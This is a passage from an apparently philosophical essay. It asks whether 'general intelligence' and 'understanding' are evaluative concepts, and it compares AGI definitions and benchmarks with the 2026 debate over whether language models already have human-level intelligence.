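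| Agent 2 | 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.300 | 0.4 × 0.125 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.450 |

Agent 1 leads on the first machine and agent 2 on the second, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged this problem. Any universal machine can imitate any other by first running a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to each environment's complexity. But even a ten-bit translation program could change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as everyone used simple reference machines.

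Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, later proved that the score is "entirely subjective", in the sense that it depends on the choice of machine. For any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent sticks to that policy but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. On a reference machine that makes this environment simple enough to dominate the sum, the policy can score as close to the maximum as we like. Similarly, AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the top score on its own reference machine, can score close to zero on another.

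In one of their simpler cases, the agent's first action determines whether it gets full reward forever or none, and this single environment has 99.9% of the weight. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001 depending on that one action, although the measure was supposed to cover performance in every possible environment.

By the agreed-facts test, the choice of a reference machine looks arbitrary rather than evaluative. Two researchers could accept every individual score and still disagree about the ranking, but they could end the disagreement by settling on a machine, and neither would have to give up a view about what matters. The choice of Greenwich as zero longitude is similarly arbitrary, but moving the meridian doesn't change the distances between cities, whereas changing the machine can reverse a ranking.

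However, people need some reason to prefer one machine, and that reason could be evaluative. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs "unnatural", but they know of no satisfactory technical standard for a natural one. They considered requiring that the chosen machine and some reference machine can imitate each other with short programs, but then the problem is how to choose the reference machine. Markus Müller had tried to rank all machines by how easily they imitate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable solution.

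Without a technical standard, the obvious reason to reject these machines is that nobody would call doing nothing maximally intelligent. This reason applies Carnap's similarity requirement. Researchers use the everyday concept to decide which formulas are acceptable, so any evaluation in that concept can affect their choice. Here the relevant judgement is about performance, since doing nothing is a bad way to achieve most goals.

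Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because no program can work out the complexity of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) sought a workable approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and noted that building a practical test from the formula is "not straightforward". Researchers rating actual AI systems have mostly compared them with people.

### Comparing machines with people

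Legg also co-wrote the best-known comparison, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), at Google DeepMind. It was meant to provide "a common language to compare models, assess risks, and measure progress", and it rates performance and generality separately. Level 0 is no AI. A level 1 or "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Levels 2, 3 and 4 correspond to the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a level 5 system outperforms everyone.

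*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo at level 4 of this scheme, but only as narrow systems. According to *AGI Defined*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the large multimodal models of 2023, which could handle images as well as text, counted as "emerging AGI". Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that the scheme treats every system as either narrow or general. They proposed five levels of generality instead, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports.

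The choice of tasks is openly evaluative. Morris and colleagues want tests to use tasks with real-world value, whether economic, social or artistic. This requirement resembles the word "goods" in Elstein and Hurka's analysis of courage, because an outsider who could not tell which tasks were valuable could not apply the definition. A researcher could avoid evaluating the tasks herself by asking people which ones they value, much as an anthropologist can report that a village prizes fine weaving without prizing it herself. But the researcher would have to decide whom to ask, and a system with unchanged abilities could lose its rating because tastes had changed.

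Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that this supposedly common language depends on values in other ways. The best scale for assessing risks may not be best for measuring progress, and designing a risk scale requires deciding which risks matter most. Morris and colleagues also rejected a rival test, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million, partly because it might create alignment risks (roughly, the danger that an AI will pursue goals its makers did not intend). Those risks are a sensible reason not to run the test, but they don't show that making money takes little intelligence.

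In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a more detailed framework. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide general intelligence into ten faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning
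- problem solving
- social cognition

Testers would give the same tasks to the AI system and to a large sample of people, then report what percentage of the people the system outperforms in each faculty. The result would be a profile with ten entries instead of a single score. Good tests do not yet exist for several faculties, including attention and metacognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build some.

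The 2023 percentiles referred to skilled adults, while the new sample would represent all adults who have finished secondary school. Most of those adults cannot program, so a system could write better code than 99% of them and still be worse than the median programmer. That system would rank near the top by the new comparison but below level 2 by the old one.

The new framework also makes "human-level" a demanding standard. Burnell and colleagues say that a system that beats the median person in all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. But few people beat the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,024 would do so. They are probably correlated, as mental test scores generally are. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, one person in 11 would. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had already complained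 that definitions of AGI require all-round ability, even though people differ greatly in what they are good at.

Burnell and colleagues left creativity off the list, partly because the quality of a new idea or picture is "highly subjective". Yet they define social cognition as including the ability to "respond appropriately in social situations". A tester would have to decide whether, for example, a blunt reply to a grieving colleague is appropriate, and people with different manners would disagree. Replacing "appropriately" with "as most people in the sample would" would remove the evaluation, but a system kinder than most people might then lose marks.

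### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, also started from human psychology, but combined the results into one number. It defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score gave equal weight to ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that underlies many IQ tests. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored a little under 60%.

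Equal weights imply that speed matters as much as mathematics, even though they look neutral. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed separately and do not count it among their ten faculties. A slow but otherwise excellent system could therefore lose up to ten points on this measure and none on theirs. They also criticise existing measures, including this one, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking solid comparisons with people.

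The method of combining the scores matters even more than the weights. Hendrycks and his co-authors used an arithmetic mean, which with equal weights is the sum of the ten scores divided by ten. A geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root, so one zero makes the result zero.

| Hypothetical system | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine abilities at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
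| Nine abilities at 100%, one at 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 1% |
| All ten abilities at 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The system with a missing ability is close to AGI and beats the all-rounder by arithmetic mean, but it scores 0% by geometric mean. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, so a geometric mean would have given both of them 0% overall. But with a geometric mean, raising the missing ability in the table from 0% to 1% also raises the total from 0% to 63%, although hardly anyone would notice the difference in practice.

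Another option is to require a minimum in every kind of ability. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores a system on each family of abilities by its worst result in that family. The system reaches a given level only if it passes a threshold in every family, so strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another.

The choice between these methods is partly a question of fact. If most jobs depend on all ten abilities at once, a missing ability will ruin a system's work and an arithmetic mean will be misleading. Burnell and colleagues similarly predict that a system with a serious weakness in any of their faculties will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They add that researchers still need to test how each faculty relates to practical work. The answer will depend on which work researchers look at. A system that translates short notices may manage without long-term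 memory, but one that looks after patients may not, so anyone who wants a single number has to decide how much each job counts.

### Can values pick out a neutral property?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list choices that people make when they define AGI, and say that every one of them involves values. These include whether to focus on economic value, whether to require physical tasks (which they call embodiment), and whether to judge a system by its internal processes or by its results.

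| Choice | Universal intelligence | Levels of AGI | Ten-ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic value | No special role | One kind of value among several | No special role |
| Physical tasks | Only as simulations | Left out | Left out |
| Process or outcome | Outcome | Outcome | Outcome |
| Human comparison | None | Skilled adults | A well-educated adult |

Some of these choices bear more than others on whether general intelligence is a thick concept. OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by economically valuable work, plainly relies on a view about which work matters. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that leaving out physical tasks also reflects values, since it privileges the mental over the physical. That doesn't seem to follow, because a swimming championship can leave out running without ranking swimmers above runners. Their claim that such choices influence which research gets money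 is more plausible, but that influence doesn't make the defined property evaluative.

Legg and Hutter count an agent as intelligent if it is good at reaching its goals, whatever they are, so a machine that filled the world with paperclips could be extremely intelligent. One could instead define intelligence to include the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing. That concept would be close to wisdom, and applying it would require value judgements. Leaving this ability out makes Legg and Hutter's concept more neutral, but may also make it less like the everyday concept of intelligence.

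Defenders of neutral definitions can accept that values guide the choice of measure but deny that this makes the measured property evaluative. They can point to the count of hypersegregated cities that Risjord and colleagues discuss, which does not depend on what anyone thinks of segregation.

In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) define intelligence by how a system works inside. They admit that the name "True Intelligence" is evaluative, calling it "a flag planted in contested territory", but say that the five architectural conditions behind it are not. For example, they ask whether a system can revise a single knowledge structure without retraining, and the answer doesn't depend on whether anyone approves.

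The reply is right about definitions that are fully specified. Once researchers have fixed the reference machine, the ten tests or the five conditions, people with quite different values can apply them and get the same answer. But several of these definitions are incomplete, because phrases such as "tasks with real-world value" and "respond appropriately" require a new judgement whenever someone writes a test.

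Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, tries to avoid this by defining intelligence as the ability to produce new examples of a concept from given ones, such as new pictures in the style of a film studio. Someone has to choose which concepts to test, but Ng says that this is "not a normative judgement", because people end up studying the concepts that meet their needs. This may well explain past choices, but it is less help to a tester who has to choose next year's concepts and decide whose needs to consider. Ng's definition is also broad enough to count a species that produces generation after generation of offspring as showing a kind of intelligence, and Carnap might have doubted that this was similar enough to the everyday concept.

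The name "True Intelligence" causes a separate problem. In 1938 the philosopher Charles Stevenson described what he called persuasive definitions, which give a word a new descriptive meaning while keeping its emotional force. He noticed that "true" and "real" often signal such a definition, as when someone says that *true* culture is imagination. "True Intelligence" fits this pattern closely. Readers who learn that a system lacks it will take this as a criticism, although they have learned only how the system is organised. Subasioglu and Subasioglu considered more neutral names but kept this one because the contrast with mimicry is central to their argument.

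The name "AGI score" can also mislead, though more mildly, because the same number would have much less prestige under a dull technical name. This difference fits the pragmatic view of "intelligence".

### Skill or the ability to learn

All these measures give at least some credit for what a system can already do. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that this is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can reach almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. For each task, his formula roughly divides the difficulty of the new situations the system learns to handle by the built-in knowledge and experience it needed. Chollet also introduced a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, meant to be easy for people and hard to practise for.

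Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after a hundred games and the other after a million. They would get the same rating for that game on the Levels of AGI, but the faster learner would score far higher on Chollet's measure. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence falls somewhere in between. They point out that an agent that learns slowly misses rewards in the meantime, so the amount of experience it needs affects its score. But they deliberately leave out computing power and brain size. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

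There is a good case for separating ability from opportunity. As Subasioglu and Subasioglu note, nobody thinks an adult unintelligent because she can't answer questions about a subject she has never come across. A test score reflects both what a system can learn and what its training happened to cover, and outsiders usually can't tell how much each contributed. Ng, by contrast, treats the speed of learning as separate from intelligence. On Ng's definition, a language model that can no longer learn still counts as intelligent if it keeps giving correct answers.

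People could agree on how many games each program needed and how well each one played, and still disagree about whether the slower learner is equally intelligent. Those who think it is less intelligent may be giving the other program credit for learning quickly. Teachers may likewise admire a pupil who understands after one lesson more than one who needed a private tutor for a year, even if both get full marks. If people favor Chollet's definition because of this admiration, an evaluation is helping to determine what counts as intelligence.

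But there is also a descriptive reason to care about efficiency, which is closer to Chollet's own. The program that needed only a hundred games will probably do better at the next unfamiliar game. Someone who wants to predict how a system will handle new tasks should therefore measure how quickly it learns, while someone who only wants an opponent for this card game doesn't need to. Carnap would have expected different purposes to require different concepts. The two sides could call one concept "skill" and the other "learning efficiency", and each would give up only the word "intelligence". If they still argued over that word, the most likely explanation would be its prestige.

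Chollet's formula openly includes values. It weights each task by how much the evaluator values skill at it, and Chollet described this weighting as subjective. Someone interested in human-like intelligence, for instance, would give almost no weight to tasks outside human experience. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that Chollet takes this range of human tasks for granted. That is a fair criticism of the weights Chollet preferred, but anyone can substitute others. Two researchers with different weights might rank the same systems in opposite orders, and they could trace their disagreement to particular numbers in the formula.

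## The 2026 dispute over whether general intelligence has already been built

On 2 February 2026, *Nature* published the commentary "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear", by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the machine learning researcher Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. They argued from clear cases rather than from a formula like Chollet's or Legg and Hutter's. In their view, people have general intelligence, a pocket calculator doesn't, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now belong in the same group as people. Philosophers began arguing about this online the same day, and many rejected the conclusion without disputing much of the evidence.

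### The argument that it has

Chen and his co-authors started from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, quotes their explanation that such a system needs both breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance and "not merely superficial engagement". They admitted that any exact threshold would be arbitrary.

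They also listed things that general intelligence doesn't require, including perfection, mastery of every subject, a humanlike way of thinking and superhuman ability, according to an article by Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego. No individual is perfect or knows everything, so it would be unfair to demand either of a machine.

Chen and his co-authors divided their evidence into three tiers. The lowest covers basic literacy and ordinary conversation. Another group at the university had found in March 2025 that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the real people for humans. The middle tier covers expert work, such as gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever make. Chen and his co-authors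 held that the best models had passed the first two tiers. They concluded that we should credit these models with general intelligence, since we credit most people with it on much weaker evidence.

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, and the comments below it quote several of their answers to objections.

| Objection | Answer from Chen and his co-authors |
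|---|---|
| Models have no body | We would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio |
| Models don't set their own goals | An oracle that gave accurate answers only when asked would still be intelligent |
| Models make things up | People have false memories and state them confidently |
| Models need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year |
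| Models have no model of the world | Having one only takes the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed |

Some of these answers need more support. The one about chess simply assumes that Chollet is wrong, since it counts the player's skill but not how efficiently he acquired it. The philosopher Will Conner objects to the answer about goals. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must form new goals when its situation changes. On that view, an oracle that only answers questions might be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent.

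The step from people to machines also needs more support. Someone who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly follow a recipe, because human abilities tend to go together, as the correlations behind g show. A model's abilities may not be linked in this way. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others. They warn against inferring general intelligence from one strong result or ruling it out because of odd mistakes. An examiner could therefore set more tests for a machine than for a person without being prejudiced against machines. Chen and his co-authors cite a broad range of evidence, which reduces the worry about uneven abilities but doesn't remove it.

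### The strongest replies

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, dispute what the models can do. They argue that developers increasingly train models on material resembling the tests, so high scores may not predict performance in unfamiliar situations. In one experiment they cite, people and language models judged the reliability of news sources and often gave the same ratings for different reasons. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or decline to judge, while the models answered confidently. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also discount the models' solutions to some open mathematical problems as rapid recombination of known techniques. Their judgement concerned the models of early 2026, and AI systems have since solved much harder problems.

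They also accuse Chen and his co-authors of weakening the historical meaning of AGI, and cite Legg and Hutter for the original standard. But Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is a scale with no threshold for AGI, so it can't show that a system falls short.

Other critics would say no however good the answers became. In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagines a look-up table that stores a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. It would pass any typed test, but he thinks nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could never exist. For 1,000-character conversations on a 30-symbol keyboard, it would need 30^1000 entries, or about 10^1477, and the visible universe contains only around 10^80 atoms.

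Maudlin knows this and says his point is conceptual. He is right that good answers don't *make* a system intelligent. But Chen and his co-authors used good answers as evidence, and such answers are better evidence in a world where no machine can store every reply in advance. When another commenter pressed him, Maudlin answered that language models prove that an unintelligent system with good answers need not be enormous. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

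In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and models as two black boxes. Engineers built the models to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and Vannacci thinks this known process explains what the models do without any need to mention intelligence. But knowing what a system learned to do doesn't tell us how it solves a given problem. Natural selection explains why people have a sense of direction, but not how someone finds her way home. Vannacci's standard also oddly implies that if neuroscientists worked out exactly how brains produce behaviour, nobody would need to mention intelligence to explain people either.

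Feser compares AI to stage magic. However good the trick is, we know it isn't real magic because we know the kind of method the magician uses. He also thinks that defining intelligence by performance is like defining gold as a yellowish metal, which fails to exclude pyrite. He takes intelligence to be the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

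The comparison with gold is useful, but it helps Feser less than he thinks. Manufacturers make both synthetic diamond and cubic zirconia to look like natural diamond, but only synthetic diamond is diamond, because of its crystal structure and not the manufacturer's intentions. Similarly, knowing that engineers designed a model to imitate human writing doesn't settle whether it forms concepts, so someone has to look at what happens inside it.

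### A borderline case or two meanings

Vagueness explains only a small part of the dispute. If "generally intelligent" were merely vague, like "bald", people who knew the facts would hesitate or agree that it could go either way. Some of the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) fit this. One commenter noted that models had not reached *peak* human intelligence, and that someone could reasonably set the bar there. But the first commenter thought that models had had human-level intelligence for more than two years, and the second wrote "No, of course not." Maudlin also does not place the models just below a threshold that slightly better answers would get them past.

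Another possibility is that the word has several meanings. Everest is the highest mountain above sea level, but Mauna Kea in Hawaii is taller when measured from its base on the ocean floor. Two people arguing about which mountain is tallest should stop once they learn this. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the commentary, takes this view of human-level intelligence, which it describes as "a complicated grab bag of abilities". It concludes that the answer to whether it has been built may be yes in one sense and no in another.

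To check whether a dispute is only about the meaning of a word, the philosopher David Chalmers suggested in *Verbal Disputes* (2011) banning the word and seeing what people still disagree about. Without "intelligent", Chen and Maudlin could agree that models give good answers on a huge range of subjects and that they produce them quite differently from people. Chen and Quattrociocchi would still disagree about how well models cope with unfamiliar situations, which is a question for further tests. Chen and Feser would still disagree about whether models have concepts. So different meanings of "intelligent" explain Maudlin's objection well, but Quattrociocchi and Feser also disagree with Chen about the world.

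### One claim under several definitions

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposed a framework in June 2026 for working out how much depends on the definition. It rates each definition of AGI as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- whether competent people could agree on the result of a test based on it
- whether it requires breadth, across domains fixed in advance or in unfamiliar conditions
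- whether it states if a system must set its own goals
- whether it specifies the standard, or the people, to compare the system with
- whether the same rule gives comparable results over time

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system qualifies, what outside check or appeal exists, and who can change the rule. A financial interest matters because a government might adopt the definition as a public standard, and few people would trust a safety standard written by the company it regulates. Aguilera Briones doesn't treat such an interest as proof that the definition is wrong.

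Aguilera Briones then applied the framework to the simplified claim that current models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What the definition measures | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on chosen tasks | Can be certified, if people accept that the tasks are broad enough |
| Ability to replace workers | Undecided without evidence of broad replacement |
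| Place on the Levels of AGI | Not certified: the models were only "emerging" |
| Full profile of human mental abilities | Not certified: the models had serious gaps, such as long-term memory |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | Not certified: the best 2025 competition entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| Nothing, because the view rejects any single threshold | No verdict |

The phrase "well-educated adult" makes the claim sound more demanding than it is. The ten-ability definition also uses the phrase, but it requires a system to match such an adult across the whole range of abilities. The claim requires a system only to outperform the adult on many tasks, and the person making the claim can choose those tasks. The commentary in *Nature* draws on broader evidence than this simplified claim, but it too relies mainly on performance.

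Only Aguilera Briones has tested the framework, choosing the definitions, writing the claim and doing all the scoring. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that nobody knows whether independent raters would agree, and discloses a professional interest in the framework, which supports a wider research programme on how countries can challenge technical standards set abroad.

The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and some of it is already out of date. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on it by November 2026. Such gains bear on Aguilera Briones's claim that better capabilities won't settle the dispute by themselves, which is true only while a system can count as AGI under some definitions but not others. A system that met all five standards would be AGI under every definition. Maudlin would still object, because none of the five requires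 a system to produce its answers in a humanlike way.

### Is general intelligence essentially contested?

Aguilera Briones explains the persistence of the dispute partly through the philosopher W. B. Gallie's 1956 idea of essentially contested concepts, such as art and democracy. People keep disputing the proper use of these concepts even though nobody involved is confused. Gallie imagined a sport in which teams play in different styles and nobody keeps an official score. Each team's supporters insist that their team plays the game best and is therefore the true champion. Gallie set out seven conditions for such a concept.

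| Gallie's condition | Does general intelligence meet it? |
|---|---|
| It credits someone or something with a valued achievement | Yes, if good performance is enough, as it is for the champions |
| The achievement has many parts, but people value it as a whole | Mostly, though *Turing cycles* doubts that it is one thing |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes: they disagree about goals, bodies and speed of learning |
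| New circumstances can change it in ways nobody could predict | Yes: language models have already forced people to reconsider it |
| Each side knows that others contest its use, and has some appreciation of their standards | Only in part |
| All sides trace their use back to a shared exemplar | Probably |
| The competition plausibly helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved | Doubtful |

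Aguilera Briones leaves open whether the parties share an exemplar, but most of those arguing about the commentary seem to share one. Chen and his co-authors call humans "paradigm examples of general intelligence", and Maudlin says we first understand intelligence through what we do. They disagree about whether the range of things people can do matters or the way they do them.

Gallie's condition that the parties appreciate each other's standards fits this dispute less well, because the participants attribute the disagreement to conceptual mistakes. Chen and his co-authors wrote of clearing away "certain confusions", Quattrociocchi and his co-authors found a "conceptual error", and Feser called the commentary "conceptually sloppy". In Gallie's example, supporters of rival teams think the other teams play worse, but they don't think the other fans have misunderstood the word "champion".

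The last condition is the hardest to meet. Arguments about intelligence have led researchers to build better tests, including Chollet's puzzles. But *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the focus on AGI "undermines our ability to choose effective goals". If that is right, the competition is making the research worse.

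Gallie's account predicts that people will keep arguing whatever evidence arrives. A few months of letters and comment threads can't confirm that, although people have argued about thinking machines since Turing's time. The account also gives only limited support to the claim that general intelligence is a thick concept. A contested concept has to be evaluative, but the evaluation can be as modest as fans calling a team the champions.

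### Arguing over the word

David Plunkett and Tim Sundell (2013) described another kind of disagreement, which they called metalinguistic negotiation. Suppose two sports fans argue about whether the racehorse Secretariat was one of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. They know the same facts about the horse. One uses "athlete" for any outstanding competitor and the other only for people, so each may be saying something true. But they still disagree about how people should use the word, which matters to them because athletes receive a certain kind of honour.

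If this is what is happening with general intelligence, we would expect people to keep arguing after noticing that they mean different things by the term, and to appeal to what will happen if one use prevails. Several of them do. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, can't see what AGI is in the commentary "beyond a category choice", and rejects that choice on the grounds that the label encourages people to trust the models too much. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors warn that overestimating AI will misplace "trust, responsibility, and authority".

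The clearest example comes from a commenter on Leiter Reports, who thought that we ask whether models have human intelligence mainly to decide how to treat them, for instance whether to give them a vote. The commenter reasoned that society will find it inconvenient to give them one, and "therefore" the models are not humanly intelligent. This would be absurd as an argument about what goes on inside a model, but it makes some sense as an argument about how to use a word.

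Metalinguistic negotiation fits this part of the dispute better than the other explanations do. It fits Feser badly, because he thinks intelligence has an essence and that he is reporting what it is. Plunkett and Sundell allow that people can negotiate over a word without realising it, but this makes their theory easy to apply and hard to refute. A better way to tell whether someone is arguing about facts or about a word is to ask what would change their mind. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors should concede if models become reliable in unfamiliar situations, which suggests that they are mostly arguing about facts. Salvaggio's worry about misplaced trust might well remain, or even grow, as models improved.

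None of this makes "general intelligence" a thick concept, since people also compete for the prestige attached to purely descriptive words, as chess players have in arguing that chess is a "sport".

### Vallor's objection

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks both sides are arguing about something that doesn't exist. In a post quoted in *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), she compares general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance that early chemists believed burning things gave off. She calls it "an outmoded scientific concept that does not refer to anything real" and says a richer scientific account can explain whatever it once explained. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary of a later talk, she urged scientists to help "delegitimise" the concept. The psychologist Steven Pinker has also called general intelligence meaningless, though he made an exception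 for the psychometric factor g.

Chen and his co-authors assume that people have general intelligence, and set aside the view that nobody does because they consider it too remote from most discussion of AI. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran sees this assumption as the important step. Chen and his co-authors say Turing would have assumed the same, but Easwaran isn't convinced. Turing had a precise idea of a universal *computer*, one that can run any other computer's program, but it isn't clear that he would have applied the idea to intelligence. A universal machine may also run a program far more slowly than the machine it imitates, which can affect whether its behaviour suits the circumstances.

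If Vallor is right, scientists should be able to explain everything that people and models do without mentioning general intelligence. This seriously challenges the claim that a model succeeds at so many tasks *because* it is generally intelligent. But chemists gave up phlogiston without concluding that nothing burns. If "general intelligence" only means doing well across a wide range of tasks, it names something real, as g does when psychologists use it only as a summary. Chen and his co-authors need little more than this weaker meaning. Vallor's view also doesn't explain why people who share an empty concept disagree so sharply about where to apply it.

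### General intelligence as a thick evaluation

If general intelligence is a thick concept, disagreement about whether it has been built should follow what people value. Some of the replies look like disputes about credit. Maudlin says that only the programmers of his look-up table would be intelligent, and a commenter on Leiter Reports says the same of the people whose writing the models draw on. Courage depends on a similar kind of credit, since someone who wanders into a burning building by mistake isn't courageous, even if she rescues a child.

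Maudlin, however, makes a comparison with fruit. A shopper who knows that people have been making convincing imitations can no longer tell at a glance whether an apple grew on a tree. Saying that it did describes its origin and does not praise it. An interest in how a system produces its answers is therefore not evidence that general intelligence is a thick concept.

Salvaggio provides better evidence. A tester can judge a model's programming without much argument by checking whether the code runs. But if a lonely person feels consoled after talking to a model, that person may say the model did its job, while a therapist may say it failed because it can't offer real company. They could read the same transcript and still disagree, because they have different views of what good consolation is. Chen and his co-authors require strong performance in practical reasoning and creative work, so nobody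 could apply their standard without making similar judgements, such as whether a story is good.

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, from August 2026, David Klotz holds that general intelligence is a "thick evaluation", a view he calls "situative intelligence". On this view, calling a system intelligent doesn't report a capacity that it carries from one situation to the next. The question in *Nature* would then be incomplete until someone specified which situations they meant. Klotz mostly assumes this view in the paper and cites another work for it, but he removed that work's details for anonymous review.

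The view fits the disagreement about consolation, but dependence on context doesn't by itself make a concept evaluative. A brown moth is camouflaged on bark and conspicuous on snow, and neither description is praise. Situative intelligence is also hard to reconcile with the word "general", since people usually call someone generally intelligent because they expect her to cope with untried situations.

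Klotz's main argument counts against any strong form of thickness. He notes that horseshoe crabs have survived for over 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans can already destroy themselves after about 300,000 years. He concludes that general intelligence may be bad for the species that has it. He may be wrong about evolution, but his conclusion doesn't sound like a contradiction. It probably would if calling a species generally intelligent meant that its intelligence was good for it.

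## Whether language models understand

Maudlin's imaginary look-up table contains a suitable reply to everything, and the most natural complaint about it is that it understands nothing. The philosopher Ned Block described a similar machine in 1981, and some people who deny that language models understand see the models as more flexible versions of it. Claims about understanding are in one way easier to assess than claims about general intelligence, because people always understand something in particular, such as a joke or a tax form.

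### Understanding as an achievement

Suppose two students can both list the causes of the First World War, but only one can say what might have happened if Russia had not mobilised. Most teachers would say that this student understands the subject and that the other has memorised the causes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) calls understanding a "cognitive achievement" that goes beyond collecting facts. It reports wide agreement among philosophers that understanding involves grasping how the parts of a subject fit together, which helps people cope with new situations.

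Philosophers usually count a success as an achievement only if it comes from the person's ability. An archer who hits the target because of a lucky gust of wind hasn't achieved much. Duncan Pritchard applies this idea to understanding and argues that the more demanding achievements are worth having for their own sake. If that worth is part of the concept of understanding, then understanding is a thick epistemic concept, where "epistemic" means concerning knowledge and belief.

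But "understand" may only describe a success, as "win" does. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle pointed out that verbs such as "win" and "cure" imply success. A doctor who treats a patient hasn't cured him if he stays ill. A speaker can say that someone won a pie-eating contest or a war of conquest without thinking the victory worth having. Similarly, a con man may understand exactly how to frighten a widow out of her savings.

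However, unlike winning at chess, understanding the First World War isn't defined by a set of rules. An examiner has to judge which connections are important enough that a student must grasp them. That judgment is partly about what caused what, but it also leaves a little room for evaluation.

### McDermott's warning

The computer scientist McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised colleagues who named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped the programs had. In the main passage, quoted by Mitchell (2021) in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, he argued that a researcher who calls his program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" until he shows that the name fits, and that the person he is most likely to mislead is himself. McDermott advised him to call it "G0034" instead and see whether he could still convince anyone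 that G0034 carried out some part of understanding.

McDermott made the same complaint about "GOAL" and about the General Problem Solver, a famous early program. According to C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*, he thought the program's name had caused "a lot of needless excitement" and proposed renaming it "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

Mitchell extends the warning to the names of tests. One benchmark was called the General Language Understanding Evaluation. After machines beat the human scores on tests of this kind, a headline said that an AI model had outperformed people in "natural-language understanding". Mitchell objects that the tests covered only very limited versions of the abilities in their names, and that machines could pass many of them by using statistical shortcuts.

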